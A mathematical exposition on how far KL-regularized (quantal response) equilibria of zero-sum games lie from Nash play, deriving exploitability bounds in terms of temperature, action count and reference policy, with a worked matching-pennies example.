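# How far KL-regularized equilibria of zero-sum games can lie from Nash play

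## Zero-sum games, exploitability and the KL penalty

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Programs that search for such a pair often solve an altered game instead, in which each player is penalized for deviating from a fixed reference policy. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by a weight, the temperature τ. The altered game has exactly one equilibrium, and fairly simple learning rules reach it, but it is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. An opponent who ignores the penalty can then win more against a policy from this equilibrium than against a Nash policy.

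### A variant of matching pennies

Each player secretly picks an action from a finite list. If player 1 picks i and player 2 picks j, player 2 pays player 1 the amount A(i,j). Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, use a small example in which the players show coins and player 1 wins on a match, with a double prize for Tails:

| Payoff to player 1 | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
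|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Heads | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1: Tails | 0 | 2 |

Players may randomize. A policy x (also called a mixed strategy) assigns a probability x(i) to each of player 1's actions, a policy y does the same for player 2, and the expected payoff is

u(x,y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ x(i)·A(i,j)·y(j).

Player 1 wants this number to be large and player 2 wants it to be small. Below, u(i,y) is the payoff when player 1 plays action i for certain, and u(x,j) is the payoff when player 2 plays action j for certain.

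Suppose player 1 shows Heads with probability p. Player 2 loses p on average by showing Heads and 2(1 − p) by showing Tails, so player 1 can guarantee only the smaller of the two. That guarantee is largest when the two amounts are equal, at p = 2/3, where it is 2/3. If player 2 shows Heads with probability q, player 1 can win the larger of q and 2(1 − q) on average, so player 2 can limit the average loss to 2/3 by choosing q = 2/3. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two players' best guarantees are equal in every finite zero-sum game, as Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) recall in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*. This common amount is the game's value, v.

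So both players show Heads two times in three, and this is the only equilibrium. The double prize on Tails makes player 1 show Tails less often, because player 2 has more to lose there and player 1's mix must leave player 2 indifferent between Heads and Tails.

In general, a pair (x̄,ȳ) is a Nash equilibrium when u(x,ȳ) ≤ u(x̄,ȳ) ≤ u(x̄,y) for all x and y. Larger games can have many equilibria. They all have the same value v and are interchangeable, meaning that player 1's strategy from one equilibrium and player 2's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. *Student of Games* (2021) gives both facts among its reasons for computing equilibria.

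### Gains, exploitability and the duality gap

For a pair that is not an equilibrium, the natural question is how much the players are leaving on the table. A player's best-response gain is what that player could add by switching to a best response while the opponent stays put:

- player 1's gain is maxᵢ u(i,y) − u(x,y);
- player 2's gain is u(x,y) − minⱼ u(x,j).

It is enough to check single actions, because the payoff is linear in a player's own policy and some single action is therefore always among the best responses. The duality gap is the sum of the two gains:

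Gap(x,y) = maxᵢ u(i,y) − minⱼ u(x,j).

Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026) give this definition in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*. The gap is never negative and is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

Kubicek and colleagues define exploitability for a single policy, not a pair. For player 1 it is v − minⱼ u(x,j), which is how far the payoff x guarantees falls below the game's value v. For player 2 it is maxᵢ u(i,y) − v. Adding the two cancels v and gives the duality gap.

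The players' gains and their exploitabilities have the same sum, but can be split between the players quite differently. If player 1 always shows Heads and player 2 plays the equilibrium mix, player 1 earns 2/3. No other policy would earn more against this opponent, so player 1's gain is zero. Player 2 could switch to Tails and reduce the payoff to zero, a gain of 2/3. The exploitabilities are the reverse, 2/3 for player 1 and zero for player 2, because player 1's policy is the weak one. If instead both players toss fair coins, the payoff is 3/4 and each could gain 1/4. The exploitabilities are 1/6 for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2, and both the gains and the exploitabilities sum to the duality gap of 1/2.

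### The penalized game and its equilibrium

The KL divergence of a policy x from a reference policy ρ is

KL(x‖ρ) = Σᵢ x(i)·log(x(i)/ρ(i)).

The KL divergence of x from ρ is zero when x equals ρ and positive otherwise. It is infinite if x uses an action that has zero probability under ρ, so a player in the penalized game can never use such an action. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Relative to a fair coin, the 2/3–1/3 mix has a divergence of about 0.057 nats, and always showing Heads has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.693 nats.

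With reference policies ρ for player 1 and σ for player 2, the regularized objective is

f(x,y) = u(x,y) − τ·KL(x‖ρ) + τ·KL(y‖σ).

Player 1 maximizes this objective and player 2 minimizes it, so each player is penalized for their own divergence. Player 2's penalty is also added to player 1's payoff, which keeps the game zero-sum but does not affect player 1's choices, because player 1 cannot change it.

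What is the best reply to a fixed y once the charge counts? Define a candidate policy b by

b(i) = ρ(i)·exp(u(i,y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σₖ ρ(k)·exp(u(k,y)/τ).

Taking logarithms gives u(i,y) = τ·log(b(i)/ρ(i)) + τ·log Z. Substituting this into the part of the objective that player 1 controls yields

u(x,y) − τ·KL(x‖ρ) = τ·log Z − τ·KL(x‖b).

Only the last term depends on x, and it vanishes when x = b. So b is the unique best reply, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly τ·KL(x‖b), an identity that Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) use in *Beyond Pessimism*, their analysis of learning KL-regularized games from a fixed dataset. At the regularized equilibrium both players reply in this way at once:

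x(i) ∝ ρ(i)·exp(u(i,y)/τ) and y(j) ∝ σ(j)·exp(−u(x,j)/τ).

This is a softmax weighted by the reference policy. If one action's payoff is τ higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e ≈ 2.72 times what it was under the reference policy.

An equilibrium exists because f is concave in x and convex in y, and the policies form closed, bounded sets. The penalty makes it unique. Suppose (x,y) and (x′,y′) were both equilibria. Interchangeability also holds in the penalized game, so x and x′ would both be best replies to y′. But the best reply is unique, so x = x′, and the same argument gives y = y′. Without the penalty, a player can have many best replies to the same opponent, as player 1 does against the 2/3–1/3 mix above.

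The regularized gap is the duality gap computed with f in place of u, so each player's best response accounts for the KL penalty. By the identity above, it equals τ times the sum of the two players' KL divergences from their penalized best responses. It is zero at the regularized equilibrium, even when the original duality gap there is positive.

### The uniform reference and quantal response

If ρ is uniform over n actions, then KL(x‖ρ) = log n − H(x), where H(x) = −Σᵢ x(i)·log x(i) is the Shannon entropy of x. Since log n does not depend on x, penalizing divergence from a uniform reference with weight τ is equivalent to adding τ times the entropy of each player's policy to that player's payoff.

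McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced this equilibrium in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, before it was used in machine learning. They were modelling people who choose better actions more often but not always, and who expect the same of others. They defined a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a fixed point of that process and fitted it to experimental data. In the logit version, choice probabilities follow the softmax above with a uniform reference. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors shrink. As τ grows, both players' strategies approach the reference, which is uniform in the logit version.

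The equilibrium depends only on the ratio of payoffs to τ. This makes it hard to infer payoffs from observed play, as Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) try to do in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, because a careful player in a low-stakes game behaves just like a careless one in a high-stakes game. It is also a reason to check units when comparing error bounds, since multiplying every payoff and τ by ten leaves the equilibrium unchanged but makes its duality gap ten times larger. For the same reason, a temperature of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the range of the payoffs.

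### One pair of policies, several reported errors

In the coin game with uniform references and τ = 1, solving the two softmax equations numerically gives a 47.8% chance of Heads for player 1 and 63.8% for player 2. The same pair then yields all of these numbers:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Player 1's best-response gain | 0.0416 |
| Player 2's best-response gain | 0.2048 |
| Sum of the gains (duality gap) | 0.2464 |
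| Average of the gains | 0.1232 |
| Larger of the gains | 0.2048 |
| Exploitability of player 1's policy | 0.1884 |
| Exploitability of player 2's policy | 0.0580 |
| Regularized gap | 0 |

Papers call several of these quantities "exploitability". *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the term for the sum. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) calls the sum NashConv and defines exploitability as half of it, the average. *Student of Games* and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also define exploitability as the average. The meaning of "ε-Nash equilibrium" varies too. In *Easy as ABCs* (2024) it means that neither player can gain more than ε, which makes the pair above a 0.205-Nash equilibrium, whereas *Last-Iterate Convergence* applies the phrase to the sum and would need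 ε = 0.246. These definitions differ by at most a factor of two, but that is enough to make a tight bound look loose.

Confusing the regularized duality gap with the original one is a more serious mistake. Cen and colleagues distinguish the two with a subscript, but Zhang and colleagues call the regularized gap simply "DualGap", and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses "Duality Gap". A theorem that this quantity goes to zero shows convergence to the regularized equilibrium, which in the coin game at τ = 1 still has an original duality gap of 0.246.

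The notation for temperature also varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues use η for the inverse temperature, 1/τ, Kubicek and colleagues use it for τ itself, and Cen and colleagues use it for a learning rate. Economists often prefer a precision λ = 1/τ, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) do in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, so that a larger number means less noise.

### What the penalty buys and what it costs

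In projected gradient descent-ascent, both players repeatedly step towards a better payoff. Without a penalty, this method diverges or cycles at any fixed step size, as Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) note in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. With the penalty, their algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, converges to the regularized equilibrium at a geometric rate. The other reason to add the penalty is to stay close to a policy that the designers already trust, and Zhang and colleagues use this reason to connect these games to the alignment of language models.

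The drawback is that training converges to the wrong point. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, say that the exploitability of magnetic mirror descent stays bounded away from zero for this reason. This is true unless the reference policies already form a Nash equilibrium, as the softmax form shows. At a Nash equilibrium, every action a player uses earns the same payoff. If the pair is also the regularized equilibrium, the exponential factors for those actions are equal and cancel, leaving the reference policy. So the regularized equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium only if it is the reference pair. Conversely, a reference pair that is a Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium under the penalty, because moving away from it gains nothing and incurs the penalty.

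Algorithms can avoid the exploitability caused by the KL penalty by lowering τ during training, or by periodically resetting the reference to the current policy, as in the Regularized Nash Dynamics method that Holeček and Lisý adopt. If τ and the reference both stay fixed, the exploitability remains. In the coin game, where payoffs range from 0 to 2, it is 0.246 at τ = 1 and approaches 0.5 as τ grows and the players move toward flipping fair coins. These figures apply only to that two-by-two game. For a game with thousands of actions, or a debate in which each action is a whole text by a language model, we need a bound that holds for any payoffs, stated in terms of τ, the number of actions and the reference policy.

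## How temperature and the number of actions bound exploitability

For a uniform reference policy, such a bound has a short proof. Let player 1 have m actions and player 2 have n. The penalty acts as a bonus of τ times the entropy of a player's own policy. Entropy over m actions ranges from zero, for a policy that always plays the same action, to log m, for the uniform policy. The bonus is therefore at most τ·log m for player 1 and τ·log n for player 2, and at the QRE neither player can gain more payoff than their maximum bonus by switching policies.

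To see this, let (x,y) be the QRE. Player 1 has no better reply to y once the bonus counts, so switching to a single action i cannot help. A single action earns no bonus, which means that

u(i,y) ≤ u(x,y) + τ·H(x) for every action i.

Taking the best such i shows that player 1's best-response gain is at most τ·H(x), which is at most τ·log m. The same argument for player 2 gives τ·H(y) and τ·log n. Adding the two gains,

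Gap(x,y) ≤ τ·(H(x) + H(y)) ≤ τ·(log m + log n).

The bound does not depend on the payoffs. With 100 actions each and τ = 0.01, the duality gap is at most 0.092. Increasing the number of actions to 10,000 each only doubles that figure, because log(100²) = 2 log 100. The argument applies to each player separately, so the limit of τ·log m on a player's gain holds for any number of players and any payoffs, not only in zero-sum games.

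The bound is informative only when it is smaller than the payoff range, because the duality gap can never exceed that range. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and each player has 100 actions, the bound becomes uninformative once τ reaches 1/9.21, or about 0.109.

The limits τ·log m and τ·log n apply to the players' best-response gains, not to the exploitability of a single player's policy, which can exceed τ times the logarithm of that player's own action count. A single policy's exploitability is only guaranteed to be at most the whole duality gap.

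### Policies that are only near the equilibrium

A training algorithm stops somewhere near the QRE, so the bound needs a version for approximate equilibria. Take any pair (x,y), and let b be player 1's penalized best reply to y. The softmax form of b means that u(i,y) equals τ·log b(i) plus a constant that is the same for every action. The constant cancels when one payoff is subtracted from another, which leaves

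maxᵢ u(i,y) − u(x,y) = τ·(maxᵢ log b(i) + H(x) + KL(x‖b)).

The first term in the bracket is never positive, because b(i) is a probability. The KL term, multiplied by τ and added to its counterpart for player 2, is exactly the regularized gap. So for every pair of policies,

Gap(x,y) ≤ regularized gap + τ·(log m + log n).

The regularized gap measures how far training still has to go, and the other term accounts for the error that would remain even if training finished.

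Cen and colleagues reach a bound of the same kind by a looser route. To find a pair with a duality gap of at most ε, they set

τ = (ε/4)/(log m + log n),

and note that the regularized objective then differs from the plain payoff by less than ε/4 at every pair of policies. The duality gap is a difference between two payoffs, each of which may be off by ε/4, so they reserve ε/2 for the effect of regularization and require the algorithm to bring the regularized gap down to the other ε/2. At the same τ, the inequality above needs only ε/4 for regularization. A temperature twice as large would therefore give the same guarantee. For 100 actions each and ε = 0.1, that means τ = 0.0054 instead of 0.0027.

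The slack arises because Cen and colleagues bound the entropy term in the regularized objective, τ·H(x) − τ·H(y), by τ times the sum of log m and log n. Both entropies are non-negative, so the size of this difference is at most τ times the larger logarithm. When both players have equally many actions, using the larger logarithm recovers the missing factor of two. The factor does not affect how their result scales with ε or the number of actions, but it matters to anyone who uses their formula to choose a temperature.

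Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, prove a related lemma for any number of players. They want a loss function that has its minima near Nash equilibria and can be estimated without bias from sampled play, and they build it from each player's projected gradient. This gradient consists of the player's marginal payoffs for each action, including the entropy bonus, with their average subtracted. At a QRE, a player's marginal payoffs are equal, so the projected gradient is zero. Away from a QRE, the player's regularized gain is at most √2 times the gradient's length, because the regularized payoff is concave and two policies are never more than √2 apart.

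For two players and unit weights, their lemma reads

ε ≤ τ·log(m·n) + 2·√L,

where L is the sum of the squared lengths of the two projected gradients. Since log(m·n) = log m + log n, the first term looks just like the standard bound. But Gemp and colleagues define ε as the largest gain of any one player, not as the sum. Their right-hand side is in fact large enough to cover the sum. For the largest gain at an exact QRE, the direct argument gives τ times the logarithm of the largest action count. With two players the lemma is thus loose by a factor of at most two, but the factor grows with the number of players. One of their experiments uses a game with seven players and two actions each, where the lemma's first term is 4.85τ and the direct argument gives 0.69τ.

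The temperature also sets a floor on probabilities. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no action can earn more than 1 above another, so at a QRE the ratio of any two actions' probabilities is at least p = exp(−1/τ). Every action therefore has probability at least p divided by the number of actions. Since τ = 1/log(1/p), halving the exploitability bound requires squaring p. At τ = 0.1, p is about 0.000045, and at τ = 0.05 it is about 0.000000002. A modest improvement in the guarantee can therefore push the probabilities of the worst actions close to zero.

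With some entropy bonuses, the bound grows faster than log n. *Nash Equilibria via Stochastic Eigendecomposition* (Gemp, 2024) uses Tsallis entropy, which is proportional to 1 − Σᵢ x(i)^(1+s) for a parameter s between 0 and 1. (The paper writes s as τ, but it is an exponent, not a weight.) For a player with n actions, the paper bounds the gain from deviating at an exact equilibrium of the altered game by s·n·log n. With 100 actions and s = 0.01, this bound is 4.6, which is vacuous because the paper assumes payoffs of at most 1. The Shannon bound for one player with 100 actions at τ = 0.01 is 0.046.

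The extra factor of n appears because Gemp multiplies the entropy by n, a constant large enough for any payoffs in his range. He uses a constant weight because it turns the equilibrium conditions into polynomial equations that standard linear algebra can solve. For two players and s = 1, the equations are linear. The guarantee at that setting is n·log n, which is already 1.39 for two actions and so rules nothing out. The size of the bonus matters as much as its shape, because the proof can never give a tighter bound than the largest possible bonus.

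### The exact gain at a quantal response equilibrium

At an exact QRE, x is its own penalized best reply. Then b = x, the KL term vanishes, and the formula for player 1's gain becomes

player 1's gain = τ·(maxᵢ log x(i) + H(x)).

*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) proves this equality for games with any number of players. The paper studies Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and chooses by a softmax over those estimates. The agents' exploration rate is the temperature. The resting points of this learning process are the QREs, and the equality follows from the equation that defines them.

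The standard bound keeps H(x) and drops maxᵢ log x(i), which is negative unless x puts all its probability on one action. Together, the two terms in the bracket equal the average of log(maxⱼ x(j) / x(i)) over actions i drawn from x. If x is uniform, every ratio is 1 and the gain is zero. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players mix uniformly at every temperature, so the QRE is an exact Nash equilibrium even though the standard bound allows a gap of 2.2τ. If x puts nearly all its probability on one action, the ratios for the other actions are huge, but those actions are rarely drawn, so the gain is again a small multiple of τ. The gain is largest between these extremes, when one action is clearly the most likely but the player often chooses others.

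The identity also contains no payoffs, so if the two policies form a QRE, they and the temperature are enough to compute the exact duality gap. Otherwise, the KL terms no longer vanish, and computing them requires the payoffs.

Hussain and colleagues apply the identity to games where each player has a separate temperature. The player with the largest product of temperature and bracket determines how good an approximate Nash equilibrium the players have reached. Their procedure lowers only that player's temperature, lets learning converge again, and repeats until it no longer does. They report that both the largest gain and the sum of the gains decreased on 500 random games with 15 players and two actions per player. Their games are not zero-sum in general, so low temperatures can prevent convergence, which does not happen in two-player zero-sum games.

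### The largest possible gain

How large can the bracket be for a player with n actions? Fix the probability p of the favourite. The only other quantity in the bracket is the entropy, and that is largest when the remaining 1 − p is spread evenly over the other n − 1 actions. The bracket then simplifies to

(1 − p)·log( p·(n − 1)/(1 − p) ).

The player chooses an inferior action with probability 1 − p, and each such choice lowers the player's payoff by τ times the logarithm.

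Raising p makes mistakes rarer. It also requires a larger payoff advantage for the favourite, so each mistake costs more. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the balance point, where the logarithm equals 1/p. At that point the bracket equals (1 − p)/p. Call this number w. Then p = 1/(1 + w), and substituting into the balance condition gives

log((n − 1)/w) = 1 + w, or equivalently w·exp(w) = (n − 1)/e.

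No combination of ordinary powers and logarithms solves this for w. The Lambert W function is the function that does: for a positive number z, W(z) is the number w for which w·exp(w) = z. It grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm, and most numerical software includes it. The largest possible bracket is therefore W((n − 1)/e), and the sharp version of the bound at a QRE is

Gap(x,y) ≤ τ·( W((m − 1)/e) + W((n − 1)/e) ).

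| Actions n | log n | W((n − 1)/e) | Ratio of W to log n | Favourite's probability in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.782 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.476 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.63 | 0.57 | 0.276 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.42 | 0.64 | 0.184 |
| 100,000 | 11.51 | 8.39 | 0.73 | 0.107 |

The improvement is useful for small games, where the sharp constant is less than half of log n. For large n, the sharp constant is roughly log n − log log n − 1, so the gap between it and log n keeps growing, but so slowly that the ratio of the two constants tends to 1.

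Hussain and colleagues state the maximum as a longer fraction with W in both the numerator and the denominator. Substituting the equation that defines W reduces this fraction to W. In the worst-case policy, the favourite's total probability is 1/(1 + W), but their lemma mistakenly describes this value as the weight on a single action in a mixture with the uniform policy. For two actions, the lemma's description would give the favourite a probability of 0.891, while the true maximum is at 0.782.

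The sharp constant applies only at the QRE itself. In the inequality for approximate equilibria, log n cannot be replaced by anything smaller. Suppose a player chooses uniformly among n actions, one of which is far better than all the others. As that action's advantage grows, the ordinary and regularized gains both become very large, and the ordinary gain exceeds the regularized gain by an amount that approaches τ·log n.

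### Games that attain the sharp bound

So far W((n − 1)/e) is only the largest value that the bracket can take for some policy. It remains to check that an actual game produces that policy, and that one game can do this to both players at once. A game whose payoff splits into one term for each player is enough:

A(i,j) = a(i) − b(j).

The opponent's choice adds the same amount to the payoff of each of a player's actions, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Player 1's softmax strategy is proportional to exp(a(i)/τ) whatever player 2 does, and player 2's is proportional to exp(b(j)/τ) whatever player 1 does. In the Nash equilibrium, each player always plays their best action.

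Now suppose player 1 has one good action, worth d, and m − 1 bad actions, each worth 0. The QRE plays the good action exp(d/τ) times as often as any particular bad one. When d = τ·log(m − 1), the bad actions together are as likely as the good one, so player 1 picks a bad action half the time and loses d each time, for an expected loss of (τ/2)·log(m − 1). The bound depends on the number of actions because, even if each bad action is very unlikely, the payoff advantage needed to make them unlikely in total grows with the logarithm of their number.

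Even odds are not quite the worst case. Setting d = τ·(1 + W((m − 1)/e)) instead produces exactly the worst policy found above. Doing the same for player 2 with n in place of m gives a duality gap of

τ·( W((m − 1)/e) + W((n − 1)/e) ),

so the sharp bound holds with equality. With 100 actions each and τ = 0.1, the good action is worth 0.363 more than the rest. Each player nevertheless chooses it only 27.6% of the time, because the other 99 actions, at 0.73% apiece, take up the remaining 72.4%. Each player loses 0.263 on average, and the duality gap is 0.526.

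*Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization* (Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues, 2026) proves the matching rate for finite games. It measures error by the Nikaido–Isoda function, which is the sum of the players' gains and so equals the duality gap here. For a game with M × N payoffs, the worst-case error is Θ((log M + log N)/β), where β = 1/τ is the inverse temperature. In the notation used here, this is Θ(τ·(log M + log N)), meaning that the worst case lies between two constant multiples of τ·(log M + log N). The Lambert W formula gives explicit constants. The ratio of W((n − 1)/e) to log n is 0.40 for two actions and rises towards 1 as n grows, so the worst-case gap is always between 0.40 and 1 times τ·(log M + log N).

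Their proof reduces the worst case to a sum of two independent single-player problems. Each problem is to determine how far a Gibbs distribution, or softmax, concentrates on the best outcomes. The argument above shows why such a reduction works for finite games. At any QRE, player 1's gain is the maximum of the payoffs u(i,y), one per action, minus their average under a softmax with temperature τ, so it depends only on those payoffs and τ. The gain therefore cannot exceed its value for the worst list of m payoffs, and the separable game gives both players their worst lists at once. Nguyen and colleagues apply the same reduction to games with continuous action sets, where the dimension of the action space replaces the logarithm.

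No proof can improve the rate to τ², or make it independent of the number of actions, if the bound depends only on τ, m and n. Multiplying the payoffs and τ by the same factor multiplies the duality gap by that factor, so the worst case over all payoffs must be exactly proportional to τ. The separable game then determines how the worst case depends on m and n.

Knowing the payoff range does not help much either when τ is small, because the worst separable game has a payoff range of only τ·(2 + W((m − 1)/e) + W((n − 1)/e)). With 100 actions per player and payoffs from 0 to 1, that game fits within the allowed range whenever τ is at most 0.138. At τ = 0.109, the standard bound becomes vacuous, but the true worst-case gap is 0.57.

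However, the worst game differs at each temperature, because its advantage d shrinks in proportion to τ. Lowering τ in a fixed game may close the gap much faster than the worst-case rate.

### The coin game at τ = 0.1

The variant of matching pennies shows how these bounds compare in a game that nobody designed to attain them. With p and q again standing for player 1's and player 2's probabilities of Heads, the two softmax conditions are

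log(p/(1 − p)) = (3q − 2)/τ and log(q/(1 − q)) = (2 − 3p)/τ.

At τ = 0.1 the numerical solution is p = 0.6406 and q = 0.6859, on either side of the Nash probability of 2/3. Player 1 shows Heads more often than Tails only if Heads has a slightly higher expected payoff, which requires player 2 to show Heads with probability slightly above 2/3. Player 2 favours Heads only if it has a slightly lower expected loss than Tails, which requires player 1 to show Heads with probability slightly below 2/3.

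Heads is then the best response for both players. It would earn player 1 an average of 0.6859 against player 2's policy and limit player 2's average loss to 0.6406 against player 1's policy. The duality gap is the difference, 0.0453. The exact identity gives the same total from the probabilities alone, as the sum of a 0.0208 gain for player 1 and a 0.0245 gain for player 2.

The standard bound for two actions each is 0.139, about three times the true gap. Using the actual entropies of the two policies in place of log 2 lowers it only to 0.128, because both policies are still fairly close to a coin toss. Almost all of the slack lies in the term that the standard proof drops. The sharp constant gives 0.056. The same calculation at other temperatures gives:

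| τ | Player 1: Heads | Player 2: Heads | Duality gap | Sharp bound | Standard bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.478 | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.557 | 1.386 |
| 0.1 | 0.641 | 0.686 | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.139 |
| 0.01 | 0.664 | 0.669 | 0.0046 | 0.0056 | 0.0139 |

At the two lower temperatures, the sharp bound is only about a fifth larger than the true gap, so the worst-case constant is a realistic estimate for this ordinary two-by-two game as well as for games built to attain it.

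The number of actions matters even when the extra actions are duplicates. Suppose player 2 in the coin game has 100 identical ways to show Tails and still only one way to show Heads. The value of the game is still 2/3, and player 1's Nash policy is unchanged. But at τ = 0.1, player 1 shows Heads with probability 0.490 in the QRE instead of 0.641, the duality gap rises from 0.045 to 0.179, and the sharp bound rises from 0.056 to 0.291.

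Nearly all of the exploitability is in the policy of player 1, who still has just two actions. That policy's exploitability is 0.176, more than twice τ·log 2, while that of player 2's policy is 0.003. The entropy bonus now draws player 2 strongly towards Tails, since a policy spread over 100 versions of Tails has much higher entropy than one that shows Heads. Player 2's policy balances this pull at equilibrium only because player 1 shows Tails more than half the time, which makes player 2 lose more by showing Tails. An opponent who ignores the bonus can show Heads every time and lose 0.490 on average instead of 0.667. Counting Tails 100 times is the same as giving it a probability of 100/101 in the reference policy, so the error depends on how that policy divides its probability among the things a player can do.

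## How the reference policy's support enters the bound

The deviation argument that gave τ·log n for a uniform reference works for any reference policy. Let (x,y) be the regularized equilibrium and z any other policy for player 1. Switching from x to z cannot help player 1 once the penalty counts, so

u(z,y) − u(x,y) ≤ τ·( KL(z‖ρ) − KL(x‖ρ) ).

A deviation can therefore gain at most τ for each additional nat of divergence. Now let z always play b, player 1's best response to y. The divergence of this policy from the reference is log(1/ρ(b)). If c is player 2's best response to x, the same argument for both players gives

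Gap(x,y) ≤ τ·( log(1/ρ(b)) + log(1/σ(c)) − KL(x‖ρ) − KL(y‖σ) ).

The two subtracted terms are the equilibrium policies' divergences from their references. Dropping them gives a simpler but weaker bound, which reduces to τ·(log m + log n) when both references are uniform. Other references can make it much smaller or much larger. If player 1's reference plays the best response half the time, player 1 can gain at most 0.69τ by deviating, however many other actions there are. If the reference plays it with probability 10^−20, the bound on that gain is 46τ.

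Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove a bound of this kind in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They wanted programs that play well but still play like people, so their reference policy, called the anchor policy, is a neural network trained to imitate human moves. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policies of their algorithm, piKL-hedge, approach a pair from which neither player can gain more than the larger of τ₁β₁ and τ₂β₂ by changing policy. Here τᵢ is player i's temperature and βᵢ is a constant that depends on the anchor policy. Their proof uses β as an upper limit on the difference between the log-probabilities of any two actions under the anchor.

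A guarantee based on β is sensitive to actions that do not matter. Suppose the reference policy plays the best response half the time and some useless action with probability 10^−20. Then β is at least 45, while the deviation argument still limits the gain to 0.69τ. The sharper bound has the drawback that b depends on the opponent's equilibrium policy. A guarantee made before solving the game therefore requires a lower bound on the reference probability of every action that could be the best response.

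### The exact gain for any reference

The exact formula for the gain at a QRE also carries over to other references. The softmax form now makes u(i,y) equal to τ·log(x(i)/ρ(i)) plus a constant, and the constant cancels as before, which leaves

player 1's gain = τ·( maxᵢ log(x(i)/ρ(i)) − KL(x‖ρ) ),

provided the reference gives every action some probability. Hussain and colleagues state the uniform case. The general formula is a direct consequence of the softmax form.

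The best response is the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor relative to the reference. If the reference is uniform, this is also the most likely action, but with other references a player may still play it very rarely.

The worst case follows in the same way as before. Write r for the reference probability of the best response and p for its equilibrium probability. For given r and p, the gain is largest when the other actions keep the relative proportions they had under the reference, which happens when they all earn the same payoff. The bracket in the exact formula is then

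(1 − p)·log( p·(1 − r) / ((1 − p)·r) ).

This is the expression from the uniform case with (1 − r)/r in place of n − 1. Its maximum over p is therefore W((1 − r)/(e·r)), and player 1's gain is at most

τ·W( (1 − ρ(b)) / (e·ρ(b)) ).

This bound also follows from the softmax form, and a separable game with one good action attains it. For a reference probability of 1/100, the constant is 2.63, whether there are 99 other actions or one. For a probability of one in a million, the constant is 10.5, while the simpler log(1/ρ(b)) gives 13.8.

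### Why the number of actions drops out

Actions that earn the same payoff get the same exponential factor in the softmax, so their combined equilibrium probability depends only on their combined reference mass. Splitting one action into a thousand identical copies therefore does not change the equilibrium if the copies share the original's mass. Duplicating Tails in the coin game changed the equilibrium only because the uniform reference gave each copy as much mass as Heads, which raised the total mass on Tails.

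Real alternatives are more often similar than identical, so it helps to have a version of the bound for near-best actions. Let S be a set of actions that each earn within δ of the best response to y. Player 1 could deviate by drawing from the reference repeatedly until an action in S comes up, and then playing that action. This policy earns at least the best-response payoff minus δ, and its divergence from the reference is exactly log(1/ρ(S)), where ρ(S) is the reference mass of the whole set. So

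player 1's gain ≤ δ + τ·log(1/ρ(S)).

The same inequality follows from the penalized payoff of the best reply, τ·log Z, where Z is the sum that normalizes the softmax. The terms of Z from S alone add up to at least ρ(S) times exp((max − δ)/τ), where max is the best-response payoff, and player 1's unpenalized payoff is at least τ·log Z. Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras (2020) also derive the formula τ·log Z in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation*, but their paper does not contain the bound, which follows directly from the softmax form.

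If the reference policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing an action within δ of the best reply, the gain is at most δ + 6.9τ. This bound holds even with infinitely many actions.

Suppose the best action has a reference probability of 10^−20, but the set of actions that earn within δ = 0.01 of it has a total reference probability of 10^−3. At temperature τ = 0.01, the bound is 0.46 using the single action and 0.079 using the set. At τ = 0.0001, the single action gives the smaller bound, 0.0046 compared with 0.0107 for the set. The inequality holds for every δ, so the bound can use whichever δ makes it smallest. Higher temperatures favour a larger δ, and so a larger set.

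Which actions are near-best depends on the opponent's policy. A bound stated without first solving the game therefore requires a reference policy that puts enough probability on good replies to every policy the opponent might adopt. A reference that does well against typical opponents may not meet this requirement.

### A better action with reference mass 10^−20

The simplest case where the reference matters has two actions and an opponent with no influence. Player 1 earns 1 from the better action and 0 from the other, and the reference plays the better action with probability 10^−20. The value of the game is 1. Player 1's gain, player 1's exploitability and the duality gap are all equal to the probability of choosing the inferior action. The softmax formula gives the following:

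| τ | Probability of the better action | Gain | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10^−16 | almost 1 | 4.13 |
| 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1.03 |
| 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.929 | 0.95 |
| 0.0217 | 0.508 | 0.492 | 0.90 |
| 0.021 | 0.827 | 0.173 | 0.87 |
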